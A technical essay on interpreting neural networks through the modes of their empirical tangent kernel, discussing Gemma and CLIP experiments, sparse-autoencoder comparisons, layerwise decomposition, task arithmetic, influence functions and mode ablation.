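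The repeated draws are better evidence. Averaged over all four, the advantage is about 0.06 for pronouns, about 0.05 for nouns, and essentially zero for punctuation and third person. The 55 comparisons are not independent, because many labels overlap. For example, every past-tense verb is also a verb, so a mode that helps with one label can help with the other. Even so, such a consistent advantage would be hard to explain by chance alone.

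Some of the matches may also be easier to achieve than they look. The labels describe the predicted word, which the model's final output determines. In every draw, the best modes came from layers 11 to 17, where the prediction may already be mostly complete. A mode there could match "noun" because it moves the scores of many nouns together, without detecting the grammar of the story so far.

### What the gradients add

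The advantage may not come from the gradients. The gradient for the MLP's output matrix combines the MLP's hidden activations with the sensitivity of the model's output to what the MLP adds. In Lin's one-layer Transformer, this sensitivity is the same for every input, so the modes of that kernel are just the principal components of the hidden activations, computed without subtracting the mean.

In Gemma, the sensitivity varies between inputs because of the later layers and the normalisation. But the hidden activations are still part of the kernel, while the PCA baseline uses the residual stream. The modes might win simply because the MLP's hidden activations separate parts of speech better than the residual stream does. A few more baselines, each with 25 directions per layer and the same split, would help to separate these explanations:

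1. PCA of the MLP's hidden activations, with and without subtracting the mean. If this matches the modes, the activations are enough to explain the result.
2. PCA of the residual stream after stretching each direction by its effect on the logits. The kernel includes this stretching, but Lin's baseline does not.
3. A kernel built from the sensitivities alone, with the same activation vector for every window.
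4. The full kernel with the sensitivities shuffled between windows. This keeps both ingredients but breaks the link between them.
5. The full kernel of the same architecture with random weights, as an untrained control.

If the full kernel beats the first two baselines by a clear margin over several draws, the gradients probably contain information about grammar that is hard to read from the activations alone. The third and fourth baselines would then help show whether that information is in the sensitivities or in how they combine with the activations.

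### Reading the highest-scoring windows

Lin also looked at the windows with the highest scores, which requires no labels in advance. The paper lists the top 20 windows for three modes chosen because they were easy to interpret.

Lin calls one mode in layer 16 an infinitive mode because the next word in all 20 stories is a verb in its base form, such as "look" or "play". But 15 of the 20 windows end in "to", and the other five end in "can", "didn't" or "didn't even", so the mode could be responding to the last word rather than to the grammar of the next one. The high AUROC for infinitives doesn't show which, because the two properties almost always occur together in these stories.

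A better test would include windows that end in the same word but have different labels. For instance, "went to" may be followed by "sleep" or "the". If the mode scores both kinds of window equally highly, it is detecting "to". A rule that predicts the label from the last word alone would also be a useful baseline for all 14 labels.

The other two lists have similar problems. In the past-tense list, all 20 next words are past-tense verbs, but 13 of the windows end in "he" or "she". In the noun list, 19 of the next words are common nouns and one is a proper noun, but 18 of the 20 also appear earlier in their windows. For example, a story mentions a puppy or a kite, and the next word is "puppy" or "kite" again. The mode might therefore mark when something is mentioned again. Children's stories often repeat nouns, so testing this would require checking whether noun windows with lower scores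 contain fewer repetitions.

Each list covers only about 2% of the dataset. Looking at windows from the middle and the opposite end of the ranking would make a wrong label less likely. It would also show whether the mode separates two kinds of text or just picks out a few extreme cases.

### Comparison with sparse autoencoders

Researchers also use top-scoring examples to interpret sparse autoencoders, or SAEs. An SAE turns an activation vector into a much longer list of numbers, most of them zero, and reconstructs the original vector from that list. Each entry, called a latent, has its own direction in activation space. Training balances low reconstruction error against few active latents, in the hope that each latent will match one feature.

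Lin compared the modes with PCA instead because the dataset of 65,536 tokens is probably too small to train an SAE. Published training runs support this:

- The SAEs in *Gemma Scope* (2024), a collection for the Gemma 2 models, each used 4 to 16 billion tokens. According to *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (2026), those for the 2B model needed 4 billion for about 16,000 latents and 16 billion for about a million.
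- That 2026 paper trained its own comparison SAEs on about 50 million tokens, after fitting a preprocessing step on 500 million.
- *Resurrecting the Salmon* (2025) used 49 million tokens for SAEs restricted to medical text.
- *Shaped SAEs* (2026) used about 28.7 million tokens, still some 440 times as many as Lin's dataset contains.

*Shaped SAEs* also needed an average Jacobian of the model and estimated it from only 1,000 prompts of at most 64 tokens, almost the same amount of text as in Lin's experiment. Estimating derivatives can take far less data than training a dictionary of thousands of latents.

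The kernel's advantage of needing little data matters less when someone has already trained the SAE. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) released SAEs for every layer of Gemma-3-270M, the model Lin studied, and a researcher can run them on the same 1,024 windows without further training. The kernel's small sample is still an advantage for models that have no SAEs, or for checkpoints during training, where each new set of weights might need a new SAE.

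A fair comparison would have to account for how SAEs divide up features. McDougall and colleagues penalised latents that are active too often, and found that they could eliminate all latents active on more than 10% of tokens. Nouns are more common than that in ordinary text, so an SAE trained with this penalty is unlikely to have a single latent for "the next word is a noun". Several narrower latents might together cover nouns, but a comparison that allowed only one latent per label would miss this. The comparison would also need to limit the number of candidates, because with about 16,000 latents in each of 18 layers, some of the nearly 300,000 would match a label on the 512 selection windows by chance.

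Modes have the opposite problem because they must be perpendicular. Suppose a kernel contains two equally strong features whose patterns over the data have a cosine of 0.5. Its modes are their sum and difference, with eigenvalues in the ratio 3 to 1, and neither mode has a cosine above 0.87 with either feature. Grammar labels such as "noun" and "singular" overlap in this way. An SAE can give each feature its own direction because its directions need not be perpendicular and can outnumber the dimensions of the activation vector.

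However, SAEs often fail to find the right directions. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) generated artificial activations from 3,200 known features in 100 dimensions, with about 20 active at a time. When some features were much more common than others, as in real text, three of the four SAE designs found only 7% to 9% of the features, and the fourth found 43%. Almost all the features they found were among the most common. All four designs explained about 71% of the variance in the activations.

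Korznikov and colleagues then trained SAEs on real activations from Gemma-2-2B while keeping each latent's output direction close to its random starting direction (cosine similarity of at least 0.8). To measure interpretability, they had one language model describe each latent from the texts that activated it most, and another use the description to predict which new texts would activate it. The predictions were right 88% of the time for these partly random SAEs and 90% for fully trained ones. When they froze the encoder weights at random values, leaving what activates each latent untrained, the predictions were still more than 70% accurate for about 30% of latents.

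The partly random SAEs also came close to the fully trained ones on two other tests. A classifier that had to recognise a concept from a single latent had an accuracy of 0.69 with the partly random SAEs and 0.72 with the trained ones. On a test of whether editing latents could change one fact about a subject without changing others, the partly random SAEs scored 0.73 and the trained ones 0.72. Korznikov and colleagues conclude that the usual tests are too weak, but this doesn't show that SAEs never find real features. McDougall and colleagues likewise note that researchers have not agreed on a reliable measure of SAE quality.

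Beating an SAE on the grammar labels would therefore be weaker evidence for modes than it sounds. The results also call for caution about modes, because a partly random direction can produce a coherent list of top-scoring windows. Modes do have one advantage over SAEs, which can learn different latents when training starts from different random weights. The network and the dataset determine the kernel's modes, apart from numerical error and rotations among near-equal eigenvalues. A researcher can therefore repeat the analysis on new windows and attribute any change larger than those effects to the choice of text.

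## Locating modes in layers, weights and data

A mode is a pattern over the data with a matching direction in weight space, so we can locate it by finding which layers' weights can move the outputs in that pattern, which change to the individual weights does so, or which inputs have large entries in the pattern. A mode can be concentrated in one of these senses and spread out in another. For example, in the modular-addition network, a wave in the number a depends mainly on the first layer's weights but spreads over all 841 pairs of numbers.

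### Which layer supports a mode

The full kernel is the sum of the layerwise kernels, so each eigenvalue also splits by layer. If K^ℓ is the kernel of layer ℓ and u_i is a mode of the full kernel, then

λ_i = u_i^T K u_i = Σ_ℓ u_i^T K^ℓ u_i.

Dividing each layer's term by λ_i gives that layer's share of the mode. The share equals the squared length of the part of the parameter direction v_i that lies in the layer's weights.

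In the one-layer modular-addition network, Lin matched the first block of modes to the Fourier features that the first layer uses, and the second block to those that the second layer uses. The layerwise kernels divide similarly, but not completely. The figures below split the average eigenvalues for the ideal Fourier solution by layer, per hidden unit and excluding the constant mode.

| Pattern | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Both | Share of layer 1 |
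|---|---|---|---|---|
| Depends on a alone or b alone | 30.0 | 3.8 | 33.8 | 89% |
| Depends on a + b alone or a − b alone | 2.1 | 15.0 | 17.1 | 12% |
| All others | 2.1 | 0 | 2.1 | 100% |

Layer 1 alone has a single cliff, because its kernel treats the sums and differences like any other pattern. Layer 2 supplies most of the second block, but its kernel also contains the waves in a and b at a quarter of the strength. The drop just below the sums and differences is therefore a factor of 4 in the layer 2 kernel and 8 in the full kernel.

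The first block is less specific to layer 1 before training. With random weights, the waves in a and b have an eigenvalue of 124 in the layer 1 kernel and 62 in the layer 2 kernel, compared with 8 and 4 for everything else. Both kernels therefore have the cliff, and layer 1 accounts for only 67% of the waves' combined eigenvalue.

### The two factors of a layerwise kernel

What a layerwise kernel can contain follows from the chain rule. Suppose that a weight matrix W multiplies the activations h(x) and passes on z = W h(x). Let d(x) be the gradient of the network's output with respect to z, which backpropagation computes. The derivative of the output with respect to the weight W_ij is d_i(x) h_j(x), so

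K^W(x, x′) = Σ_ij d_i(x) h_j(x) d_i(x′) h_j(x′) = [d(x) · d(x′)] [h(x) · h(x′)].

The first factor is the similarity of the backpropagated gradients, and the second is the similarity of the activations entering the weights. Two inputs are similar under this kernel only if both factors are large.

Multiplying the activation similarities by the gradient similarities can hide a feature that one of them shows clearly. For example, suppose there are four images, one for each combination of two colours and two shapes. If the incoming activations depend only on colour and the returning gradients only on shape, with similarity 1 for a match and 0 otherwise, the product is 1 for an image with itself and 0 for every other pair. All four eigenvalues are then equal, so the kernel has no distinct mode for colour or shape, although the principal components of the activations would show colour.

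The formula holds when the network uses W once per input. A Transformer applies the same matrix at every token position, so the gradient is a sum over positions, and the kernel is a sum of products over all pairs of positions. In Lin's one-layer Transformer, the feed-forward and unembedding weights affect the answer only at the last position, so a single product is enough. In the lower layers of Gemma-3-270M, activations at earlier positions also influence the prediction through attention, so the kernel requires the full sum.

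For the unembedding matrix, the first factor disappears. The score of output c is the product of one row of the matrix with the final activations r(x), so d(x) is a list with a 1 in position c and 0 elsewhere, whatever the input. The layerwise kernel of that output is

K(x, x′) = r(x) · r(x′).

Its modes are the principal components of the final activations, computed without subtracting the mean. If these modes match a feature, then that feature is prominent in the final activations, and one could learn this without computing any gradients.

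This changes how to read Lin's layerwise results for the Transformer. The features below are the waves at the two key frequencies, and every match was nearly complete.

| Weights | Leading five modes | Next four modes |
|---|---|---|
| Attention value and output matrices | a and b | Not reported |
| Feed-forward input matrix | a and b | Not reported |
| Feed-forward output matrix | a and b | Sum |
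| Unembedding matrix | Sum | a and b |

In the last two rows, the backpropagated gradient is the same for every input, so four of the six sets of modes are uncentred principal components of activations. Only the attention matrices and the feed-forward input matrix can be used to test whether input-dependent gradients add or remove anything.

The leading features change down the table from the separate numbers to their sum, which fits the order in which the known algorithm computes them. The closest match for each set of modes was also the same in all four additional runs, even where the match was incomplete. But a layerwise kernel depends on the activations that arrive at the layer. The unembedding has modes for the sum because earlier weights have already computed it. A mode's appearance in a layer shows that changing that layer's weights would move the output in that pattern, but the computation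 that produced the feature may happen in an earlier layer.

### Layers in deeper networks

In Gemma-3-270M, the layer that supplies the best mode is much less stable. Lin recorded this layer for each grammar label in four random draws of the dataset. It was layer 16 for past tense and layer 12 for proper nouns in every draw, but it varied for the other labels. The best noun mode came from layers 15, 16, 16 and 12, and the best pronoun mode from layers 13, 17, 14 and 17.

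The model did not change between draws, so these shifts come from the choice of text. Because the residual stream carries information from layer to layer, several neighbouring layers may contain almost equally good modes. A small difference on the selection windows would then determine which one is selected. Averaging each layer's best score over several draws would show whether a label has a distinct peak or a broad plateau across layers. Lin computed kernels only for the feed-forward output matrices, so the experiment could not have found a better mode in the attention weights.

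*Feature Learning and Signal Propagation in Deep Neural Networks* (2021) reports that the alignment of layerwise kernels with class labels generally rises with depth, peaks at some hidden layer and falls again, with the lowest values in the first and last layers. The low alignment in the top layers that Baratin and colleagues could not explain fits this pattern. The 2021 paper proposes the Equilibrium Hypothesis, that the peak depends on how signals propagate through the network. If that is right, a peak in the middle is partly a property of the architecture, and its position is weak evidence about where the network computes the class.

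### Which weights move a mode

The parameter direction of a mode follows from its eigenvector:

v_i = J^T u_i / s_i.

A mode's direction in weight space, v_i, is a weighted sum of the output gradients on all N inputs, with the mode's entries as coefficients. A network weight has a zero entry in v_i only if its derivative is zero on every input or the contributions from different inputs happen to cancel. Both are uncommon, so most modes involve most of the network's weights.

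The spread also arises because v_i/s_i is the shortest weight change that moves the outputs by u_i to first order, and the shortest change is shared among all the weights that can contribute. Suppose f(x) = (w_1 + w_2)x. Raising w_1 by 1 has the same effect as raising both weights by 1/2, but the second change has length 0.71 instead of 1. The parameter direction is therefore (1, 1)/√2. With a thousand such weights, each would have an entry of about 0.03, even though any one of them could produce the whole effect.

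For a single weight matrix, the direction has more structure than a list of numbers suggests. Arranged as a matrix, it is

V_i = (1/s_i) Σ_n u_i(x_n) d(x_n) h(x_n)^T.

Each term is the product of a column and a row, so it has rank one. If d(x) is the same for all inputs, the sum also has rank one, and the mode corresponds to changing how strongly the layer responds to one pattern of activations. If d(x) varies between inputs, the rank can be as high as the number of inputs or the size of the matrix allows.

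Other methods look for sparse or separable parts directly. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025) introduces attribution-based parameter decomposition, which learns to divide a network's weights into components. For each input, it estimates from gradients how much each component matters to the output, selects the few most important, and trains them to reproduce the network's output by themselves. It also penalizes the total rank of the active components' matrices across all layers, which discourages components from using more ranks or layers than they need.

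A component is a part of the existing weights, trained to reproduce what the network does on some inputs, whereas a parameter direction is a small change to the weights that need not resemble anything already there. Directions also have to be perpendicular. A typical mode has non-zero entries on most inputs, while the decomposition is designed to produce components that are inactive most of the time. The network and the dataset determine the modes without any further training, but the decomposition also depends on how many components may be active and how strong the penalties are.

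*The Local Interaction Basis* (2024) looks for separable parts in the activations instead. The method uses the Jacobian between adjacent layers, which measures how one layer's activations respond to small changes in the previous layer's. It aligns the basis with the Jacobian's singular vectors, drops directions that do not affect the output, and orders the rest by their effect on the next layer. The aim is for each feature to interact with only a few features in the adjacent layer.

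The method isolated relevant features in toy models trained on modular addition and CIFAR-10, but it did not work well on two small language models, TinyStories-1M and GPT2-small. In the language models, the interactions were sometimes sparser than with a basis from principal component analysis, but they remained fairly dense, and the features were no easier to interpret. Kernel modes may also work poorly on language models, since they have succeeded mainly on the same kind of toy task. The results also suggest that learning alone does not make the singular vectors of a network's Jacobian sparse.

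### Which inputs a mode covers

A mode is localized in the data if the entries of u_i are close to zero outside one group of inputs. Because J v_i = s_i u_i, moving the weights a small distance along v_i then changes the outputs on that group and has little effect on the others, even if v_i involves every layer.

Ortiz-Jimenez, Favero and Frossard (2023), in *Task Arithmetic in the Tangent Space*, looked for such modes in CLIP, a model pre-trained to match images with text. They wanted to explain task arithmetic, a method of editing a model by adding and subtracting task vectors. Fine-tuning on task t moves the pre-trained weights θ_0 to θ_t, and the task vector is the difference τ_t = θ_t − θ_0. Adding several task vectors to θ_0 can give one model that performs well on all the tasks, while subtracting one can make the model forget that task.

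For task vectors to combine cleanly, adding one task's vector τ to the weights must not change the outputs on another task's data. In the linearised network, adding τ changes the output on x by τ · ∇f(x; θ_0), so this product must be zero for every x in the other task. Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues prove that this holds if each task uses only modes that vanish outside its own data.

To test this, they took 200 images each from RESISC45, a dataset of aerial photographs, and Cars. For each output of the pre-trained model, they computed the kernel between the RESISC45 images and the images of both datasets and took its singular value decomposition. They then summed the squared entries of the resulting patterns for each image. This sum, called the local energy, was much higher on RESISC45 images than on car images. Other pairs of datasets gave similar results. The patterns were also somewhat concentrated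 in a randomly initialised model, but far less so.

Part of the contrast may come from the method. If the same 200 RESISC45 images supply the rows of the matrix and half of its columns, each image is compared with itself once, and an image's similarity to itself is usually much larger than its similarity to another image. That alone would raise the energy on those 200 images and could explain the concentration in the random model. Adding 200 new RESISC45 images as columns would show how much of the energy comes from the dataset and how much from the particular images. The stronger concentration after pre-training still needs another explanation, because the random model has the same bias.

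The result is also coarse, because aerial photographs differ from pictures of cars in almost every respect. Separating the two does not show that any mode corresponds to a narrower feature, such as an airport or a wheel.

Concentrated modes are sufficient for task arithmetic, but Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues note that they are not always necessary, because several widespread modes can cancel on the other task's data. For example, with one input per task, the modes (1, 1)/√2 and (1, −1)/√2 each cover both inputs, but their sum is zero on the second. Fine-tuning does not reliably produce such a cancellation. If the eigenvalues are 3 and 1, the kernel has 2 on the diagonal and 1 elsewhere, and fitting an output of 1 on the first input alone also changes the output on the second by 0.5.

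### Adding and subtracting task weights

The editing experiments used eight image classification tasks. The figures below are for ViT-B/32, the smallest of the three CLIP models that Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues edited in the main experiments. The last column shows the results of fine-tuning and editing the linearised network, whose behaviour the kernel determines.

| Accuracy (%) | Pre-trained | Ordinary fine-tuning | Linearised fine-tuning |
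|---|---|---|---|
| Eight tasks, after adding all eight vectors | 48.4 | 71.4 | 76.5 |
| Target task, after subtracting its vector | 48.4 | 24.0 | 10.9 |
| ImageNet, after the same subtraction | 63.4 | 60.7 | 60.8 |

Linearised models combined tasks better than ordinarily fine-tuned models. They also forgot more of the tasks they were meant to forget, with almost the same loss of accuracy on ImageNet. Their advantage was smaller in the largest model, where adding task vectors gave 88.5% accuracy with linearised fine-tuning and 85.1% with ordinary fine-tuning.

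The modes cannot explain everything that ordinary models do. When Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues added the ordinary task vectors to the linearised network, average accuracy fell from 71.4% to 57.1%. The ordinary models therefore rely on nonlinear effects of the weight changes, which the kernel at the pre-trained weights does not describe.

Pre-training is essential to the effect. When the model started from random weights, ordinary fine-tuning reached an average of 48.5% on single tasks, but adding the vectors gave only 5.5%, compared with 5.3% before any training. *The Physics of Data and Tasks* (2025) lists how pre-training produces this separation as an open question.

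One proposed cause is that the model uses different features for different tasks. Liu, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Enforcing Weight Disentanglement in Task Arithmetic*, prove that task vectors do not interfere in the linearised network if no feature affects the output on both tasks. They add that real tasks often share features, so the condition rarely holds. They also report that the columns of CLIP's weight matrices are nearly perpendicular, which they treat as indirect evidence for some specialisation. But the angle between two random vectors in 768 dimensions is also typically within about two degrees of 90, so CLIP's columns need to be compared with those of a randomly initialised model.

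The amount of interference has a simple expression in modes. Porrello, Buzzega and colleagues (2026), in *Dataless Weight Disentanglement in Task Arithmetic via Kronecker-Factored Approximate Curvature*, start from the squared change that a new vector τ causes in the linearised network's outputs on another task. Up to a constant, this is

τ^T J^T J τ = Σ_i λ_i (v_i · τ)²,

where J, λ_i and v_i belong to the other task's data. A new task vector does the most damage when it points along the other task's leading parameter directions. Porrello and colleagues penalise this quantity during fine-tuning, which requires J^T J but not the other task's images.

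Since J^T J is too large to store, Porrello and colleagues approximate it one layer at a time by combining two small matrices, one for the incoming activations and one for the returning gradients. These are the two components of the layerwise kernel, averaged separately over the data. The approximation loses track of which gradient belongs to which activation and ignores interactions between layers. They still report state-of-the-art results for adding and subtracting tasks, so a rough estimate of which directions are in use seems to be enough to keep tasks separate. Identifying individual modes requires more detail, because a mode can depend on how gradients and activations are paired.

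### Influence functions

Influence functions locate a prediction in the data in another sense, by estimating which training examples the prediction depends on. The influence of a training example z on the output at x is, up to sign and scale,

∇f(x)^T H^(−1) ∇L(z),

where H is the Hessian of the training loss and L(z) is the loss on z. For a well-fitted network with squared loss, H is close to J^T J. Researchers usually add a small damping term δ to the diagonal so that the inverse exists. On inputs from the dataset, the kernel and the influence then weight the same modes differently:

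K(x, z) = Σ_i λ_i u_i(x) u_i(z)

influence ≈ r(z) Σ_i [λ_i / (λ_i + δ)] u_i(x) u_i(z),

where r(z) is the error on z. In the two-weight network from the worked example, the eigenvalues are 22 and 2, so the first mode counts 11 times as much as the second in the kernel. With a damping of 2, the factors in the influence are 0.92 and 0.50, a ratio of less than 2. Without damping, both are 1.

Influence functions are therefore suited to finding which examples shaped a single prediction, where a rare pattern may matter as much as a common one.

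### Equal functions, different locations

The main objection to locating modes by layer is that the answer can change when the function does not. Consider f(x) = abx, a network with one weight in each of two layers. The derivative with respect to a is bx and the derivative with respect to b is ax, so

K(x, x′) = b² x x′ + a² x x′.

The first term is the kernel of a, and its share of the total is b²/(a² + b²). With weights (a, b) = (1, 1), the share is 50%. With (2, 1/2), the network still computes f(x) = x, but the share falls to 1/17, or about 6%. An observer therefore cannot determine the share from the network's behaviour alone.

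The same freedom can reorder the modes of a larger network. In the modular-addition network, raising all input weights by 25% and multiplying the output weights by 0.64 leaves every output unchanged, because the hidden units square their input. The layer 1 kernel shrinks by a factor of 1.56 and the layer 2 kernel grows by a factor of 2.44. For the ideal Fourier solution, the eigenvalue of the waves in a and b falls from 33.8 to 28.4, while that of the sums and differences rises from 17.1 to 38.0, so the second block becomes the first. Both blocks remain, but their order in the full kernel reflects the relative scale of the two layers as much as anything the network has learned.

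Layer normalisation, which Lin's Transformer lacked, would not make the shares unique. If a normalisation step cancels the scale of the weights before it, doubling those weights leaves the output unchanged but halves their gradients, which cuts their contribution to the kernel to a quarter.

One response is to analyse each layer separately and divide its kernel by its trace. In f(x) = abx, the normalised kernel of a is the same for both sets of weights. This protects Lin's layer-by-layer matches and the alignment curves against a uniform rescaling of whole layers. But every layer's kernel then has a trace of 1, so we can no longer tell which layer contributes most to a mode.

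Normalising by layer also fails when individual hidden units are rescaled. Let f(x) = a_1 b_1 x_1 + a_2 b_2 x_2, where a_1 and a_2 are the first-layer weights and the two inputs vary independently and equally. With all weights equal to 1, each input contributes half of the trace of the first layer's kernel. Changing a_1 to 2 and b_1 to 1/2 preserves the function, but the first input's share drops to 20%. ReLU networks allow this rescaling for every hidden unit.

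A second reply is to measure weight changes in the way the optimiser does. Many optimisers multiply the gradient by a matrix M before each step. The change in the outputs is then

Δf ≈ −η J M J^T g,

so J M J^T takes the place of the ordinary kernel. Suppose that one rewrites the weights as w′ = Aw for an invertible matrix A. The Jacobian becomes J A^(−1), and the new kernel equals the old one if M becomes A M A^T. Plain gradient descent keeps M equal to the identity under every rescaling, which is why its kernel changes.

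Adam, a common optimiser, divides each weight's gradient by the square root of a running average of its square. If we ignore Adam's other details, the share of a in the kernel of f(x) = abx becomes |b|/(|a| + |b|). For the weights (2, 1/2) this is 20%, compared with 6% under the ordinary kernel and 50% for the balanced network, so Adam reduces the dependence on scale but does not remove it. Dividing by the average square instead of its square root would give 50% for both sets of weights. The difference between the kernels matters for the experiments above because Lin, and Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues, trained with AdamW, a version of Adam with weight decay, but analysed the ordinary kernel J J^T. The running averages can become very small near the end of training, so a researcher would have to record them over a longer period.

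Using the inverse of J^T J as M makes the kernel independent of any linear change of weights. But every non-zero eigenvalue then equals 1, as with undamped influence functions, so the eigenvalues no longer rank the modes. Any ranking by eigenvalue therefore depends partly on the scale of the weights.

The last reply is to fix a convention, which training already partly does. Gradient descent with very small steps keeps the difference a² − b² in f(x) = abx constant, and adding weight decay of strength μ shrinks it as e^(−2μt). With weight decay and enough training, the network approaches a² = b² and a share of 50%. Training has then selected particular weights from the equivalent ones, which is a reason to prefer them to an arbitrary choice. For networks without this balance, a researcher could rescale each hidden unit until its incoming and outgoing weights have equal length, and then compute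 the kernel.

Fixing the scale of the parameters still leaves the choice of axes open. If part of a network is linear, rotating its hidden units and undoing the rotation in the next layer preserves the function, the layerwise kernels and each layer's share of a mode. But the rotation can turn a parameter direction with a few large entries into one with many small entries. A claim about how many weights a mode uses therefore needs a reason to prefer the network's own units, such as a nonlinearity that acts on each unit separately.

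## Removing modes and measuring the effect

A mode that matches a feature may not carry anything the network relies on. Lin describes the paper's results as "correlational, not causal" and reports no intervention on a mode. Nobody seems to have published an experiment that removes an eNTK mode from a trained network and measures the damage. The available evidence comes from kernel predictors, where modes are simple to remove, and from networks in which researchers removed related directions instead.

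"Removing a mode" can mean four different operations.

| What changes | Operation | What it tests |
|---|---|---|
| The kernel predictor | f̂(x) → f̂(x) − (u_i · y) F_i(x) / λ_i | Whether the predictor needs the mode |
| The trained weights | w → w − c v_i | Whether the finished network needs the mode |
| Each training update | Δw → Δw − (v_i · Δw) v_i | Whether learning needs the direction |
| The activations of a layer | h → h − (e · h) e | Whether later layers need the direction e |

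When editing the trained weights, the researcher has to choose c. Setting c = v_i · w removes the weights' entire component along v_i, while c = v_i · (w − w_0) removes only the change in that component since initialisation.

In the lazy regime, undoing the weights' movement along v_i has the same effect on the training data as dropping the mode from the kernel predictor, if the output started at zero and now fits the targets. The outputs have changed by J(w − w_0), so undoing the movement along v_i subtracts the part of that change along u_i. Most networks of interest have left the lazy regime, so a result for one operation may not hold for another.

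Editing weights and editing activations are equivalent in the output layer. There a single output is a · r(x), where a is a row of output weights and r(x) the final activations, so a mode's parameter direction is also a direction e in activation space. Taking e out of the weights gives

[a − (a · e) e] · r(x) = a · [r(x) − (e · r(x)) e],

which is the output after projecting e out of the activations. The equality is exact however large the edit is. In earlier layers, a parameter direction can combine many activation patterns with many backpropagated gradients, so there may be no single activation direction that corresponds to it.

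### Dropping modes from the kernel predictor

The kernel predictor is a sum over modes, so removing a mode deletes one term. If κ stays fixed, the remaining coefficients don't change. In the three-mode example with κ fixed, deleting mode 1 raised the squared error by 0.99, and deleting mode 2 raised it by 3.

These figures are for the average over training sets. A predictor fitted to a single pair of examples also picks up spurious signal, mostly along mode 1. When that signal is included, deleting mode 1 lowers the expected error by about 0.1, while deleting mode 2 still raises it by 2.7.

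Refitting the predictor after the deletion changes the result further. Without mode 1 in the kernel, κ falls from 1 to about 0.44, and regression recovers 69% of mode 2 instead of 50%. The predicted test error drops from 2.65 to 2.08, even though a fifth of the target's energy lay along the deleted mode. Without mode 2, the error rises to 7.75. This calculation uses only two examples, and the effect would be smaller with more data. Whether a mode appears helpful or harmful can therefore depend on whether the researcher refits the predictor.

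### Keeping only the robust modes

Tsilivis and Kempe used this operation to study adversarial examples. Most of their results are about the kernels of infinitely wide networks, which have closed-form expressions, rather than the eNTK of a trained network. They recognised the ten MNIST digits using kernels computed on 50,000 training images, and told cars from aeroplanes in CIFAR-10 using kernels computed on 10,000.

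Each mode's term in the predictor is treated as a separate classifier. With two classes, the sign of the term gives the predicted class. A mode's usefulness is this classifier's accuracy on held-out images. Its robustness is the accuracy after an attack on that term alone. The attack takes one step along the sign of the gradient and changes each pixel by 0.3 on MNIST or 8/255 on CIFAR-10. A mode counts as robust if the attack can't drive its accuracy to about zero.

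Tsilivis and Kempe plotted the first 100 modes for several fully connected and convolutional architectures. Across architectures and on both datasets, the modes with the largest eigenvalues tended to be robust. Some were also easy to interpret. On the car images, the fourth mode seemed to represent an image's dominant colour and the fifth its horizontal edges. Many other modes were useful but not robust, and these looked random to people. Since gradient descent fits modes with large eigenvalues first, a wide network should learn robust patterns before brittle ones, which would explain why robustness can fall while accuracy is still rising.

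The usefulness score ignores the size of a term, so it doesn't measure how much the full predictor depends on the mode. Suppose a mode takes only the values 1 and −1 and agrees with the labels on 60% of images. It is better than chance at telling two equally common classes apart, but its correlation with the labels is 0.2, so it accounts for only 4% of the labels' energy.

If brittle modes cause adversarial mistakes, deleting them should produce a robust classifier. To test this, Tsilivis and Kempe ranked the modes by robustness on a validation set and built predictors from the r most robust ones, keeping their original eigenvalues. They attacked these predictors with one-step and ten-step attacks, designed against either the reduced predictor or the full one. For cars and aeroplanes, keeping the most robust modes gave some robustness, and an intermediate r worked best. On the ten digits,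 no r gave good accuracy without sacrificing robustness. They conclude that the robust modes of a standard model are unlikely to be enough for robust classification.

One reason may be that a sum of robust modes isn't always robust. Suppose two modes contribute 3 and −2 to an image's score, and an attack that targets either mode alone can move its contribution toward zero by 1. Neither contribution changes sign, so both modes are robust on this image. But their sum is only 1, and an attack that lowers both contributions by 1 turns it into −1. Scoring modes one at a time misses such combinations.

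Tsilivis and Kempe also tracked the eNTK of a six-layer convolutional network on CIFAR-10 over 200 epochs of standard or adversarial training. The kernel rotated faster and settled sooner under adversarial training than under standard training. Its top 20 modes also accounted for a larger share of its squared eigenvalues, and its overall size ended up orders of magnitude smaller. Tsilivis and Kempe infer that the network comes to depend more on its robust modes. This assumes that the leading modes of the eNTK are robust, as they were for the infinite-width kernels. Removing those modes from the trained network would test this assumption directly.

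### Moving the trained weights along a mode

Moving the network's weights by −c v_i changes its outputs on the dataset by −c s_i u_i to first order, because J v_i = s_i u_i. Canceling the part of the output f that lies along u_i therefore requires c = (u_i · f)/s_i. A weaker mode requires a larger step for the same change in output, so the first-order approximation is likely to fail sooner for weak modes.

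To find where it fails, compare the actual change with the predicted one at several step sizes:

error(c) = ‖f(w − c v_i) − f(w) + c s_i u_i‖ / (|c| s_i).

For a smooth network and small c, this relative error is proportional to c, so halving the step should roughly halve it.

In the two-weight network f(x) = b(x + a)², with a = 0 and b = 1/2, the first mode's direction in (a, b) is (1, 2)/√5. Subtracting c = 0.447 times this direction from the weights cancels the mode and gives a = −0.2 and b = 0.1.

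| Input | Original output | First-order prediction | Actual output |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.14 |
| 1 | 0.5 | −0.1 | 0.06 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 0.32 |

The relative error is 19% for the full step and 10% for a half step. The edit removes most of the output at input 2, as intended, but it also removes much more than predicted at input −1. An experimenter who looked only at the final outputs might attribute that extra reduction to the mode.

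Projecting a direction out of the weights doesn't always cancel the mode. Homogeneous networks satisfy Jw = Df, where D is the power with which the output scales with the weights. Multiplying both sides by u_i^T gives

v_i · w = D (u_i · f) / s_i.

To first order, the projection subtracts D times the output along the mode. Lin's one-layer network for modular addition has D = 3 because its hidden units square their input. Projecting out a mode would therefore change the mode's contribution from 1 to −2, and reaching zero would take a third of that step.

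The same formula limits what the edit can reveal about intermediate features. The waves in a and in b that make up the first block of modes do not appear in the ideal output, so the weights have no component along their parameter directions and projecting those directions out changes nothing. Moving the weights along such a direction would add one of these waves to the output, but would not necessarily stop the hidden units from using it. Testing whether the network needs these waves to compute the sum requires removing them from the activations.

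### Directions that barely change the outputs

Most directions in weight space have almost no effect on a network's outputs on any given dataset. With 1,000 inputs, one output per input and 100 million weights, at most 1,000 independent directions change the outputs to first order. The remaining directions, at least 99.999% of the dimensions, leave all 1,000 outputs unchanged to first order.

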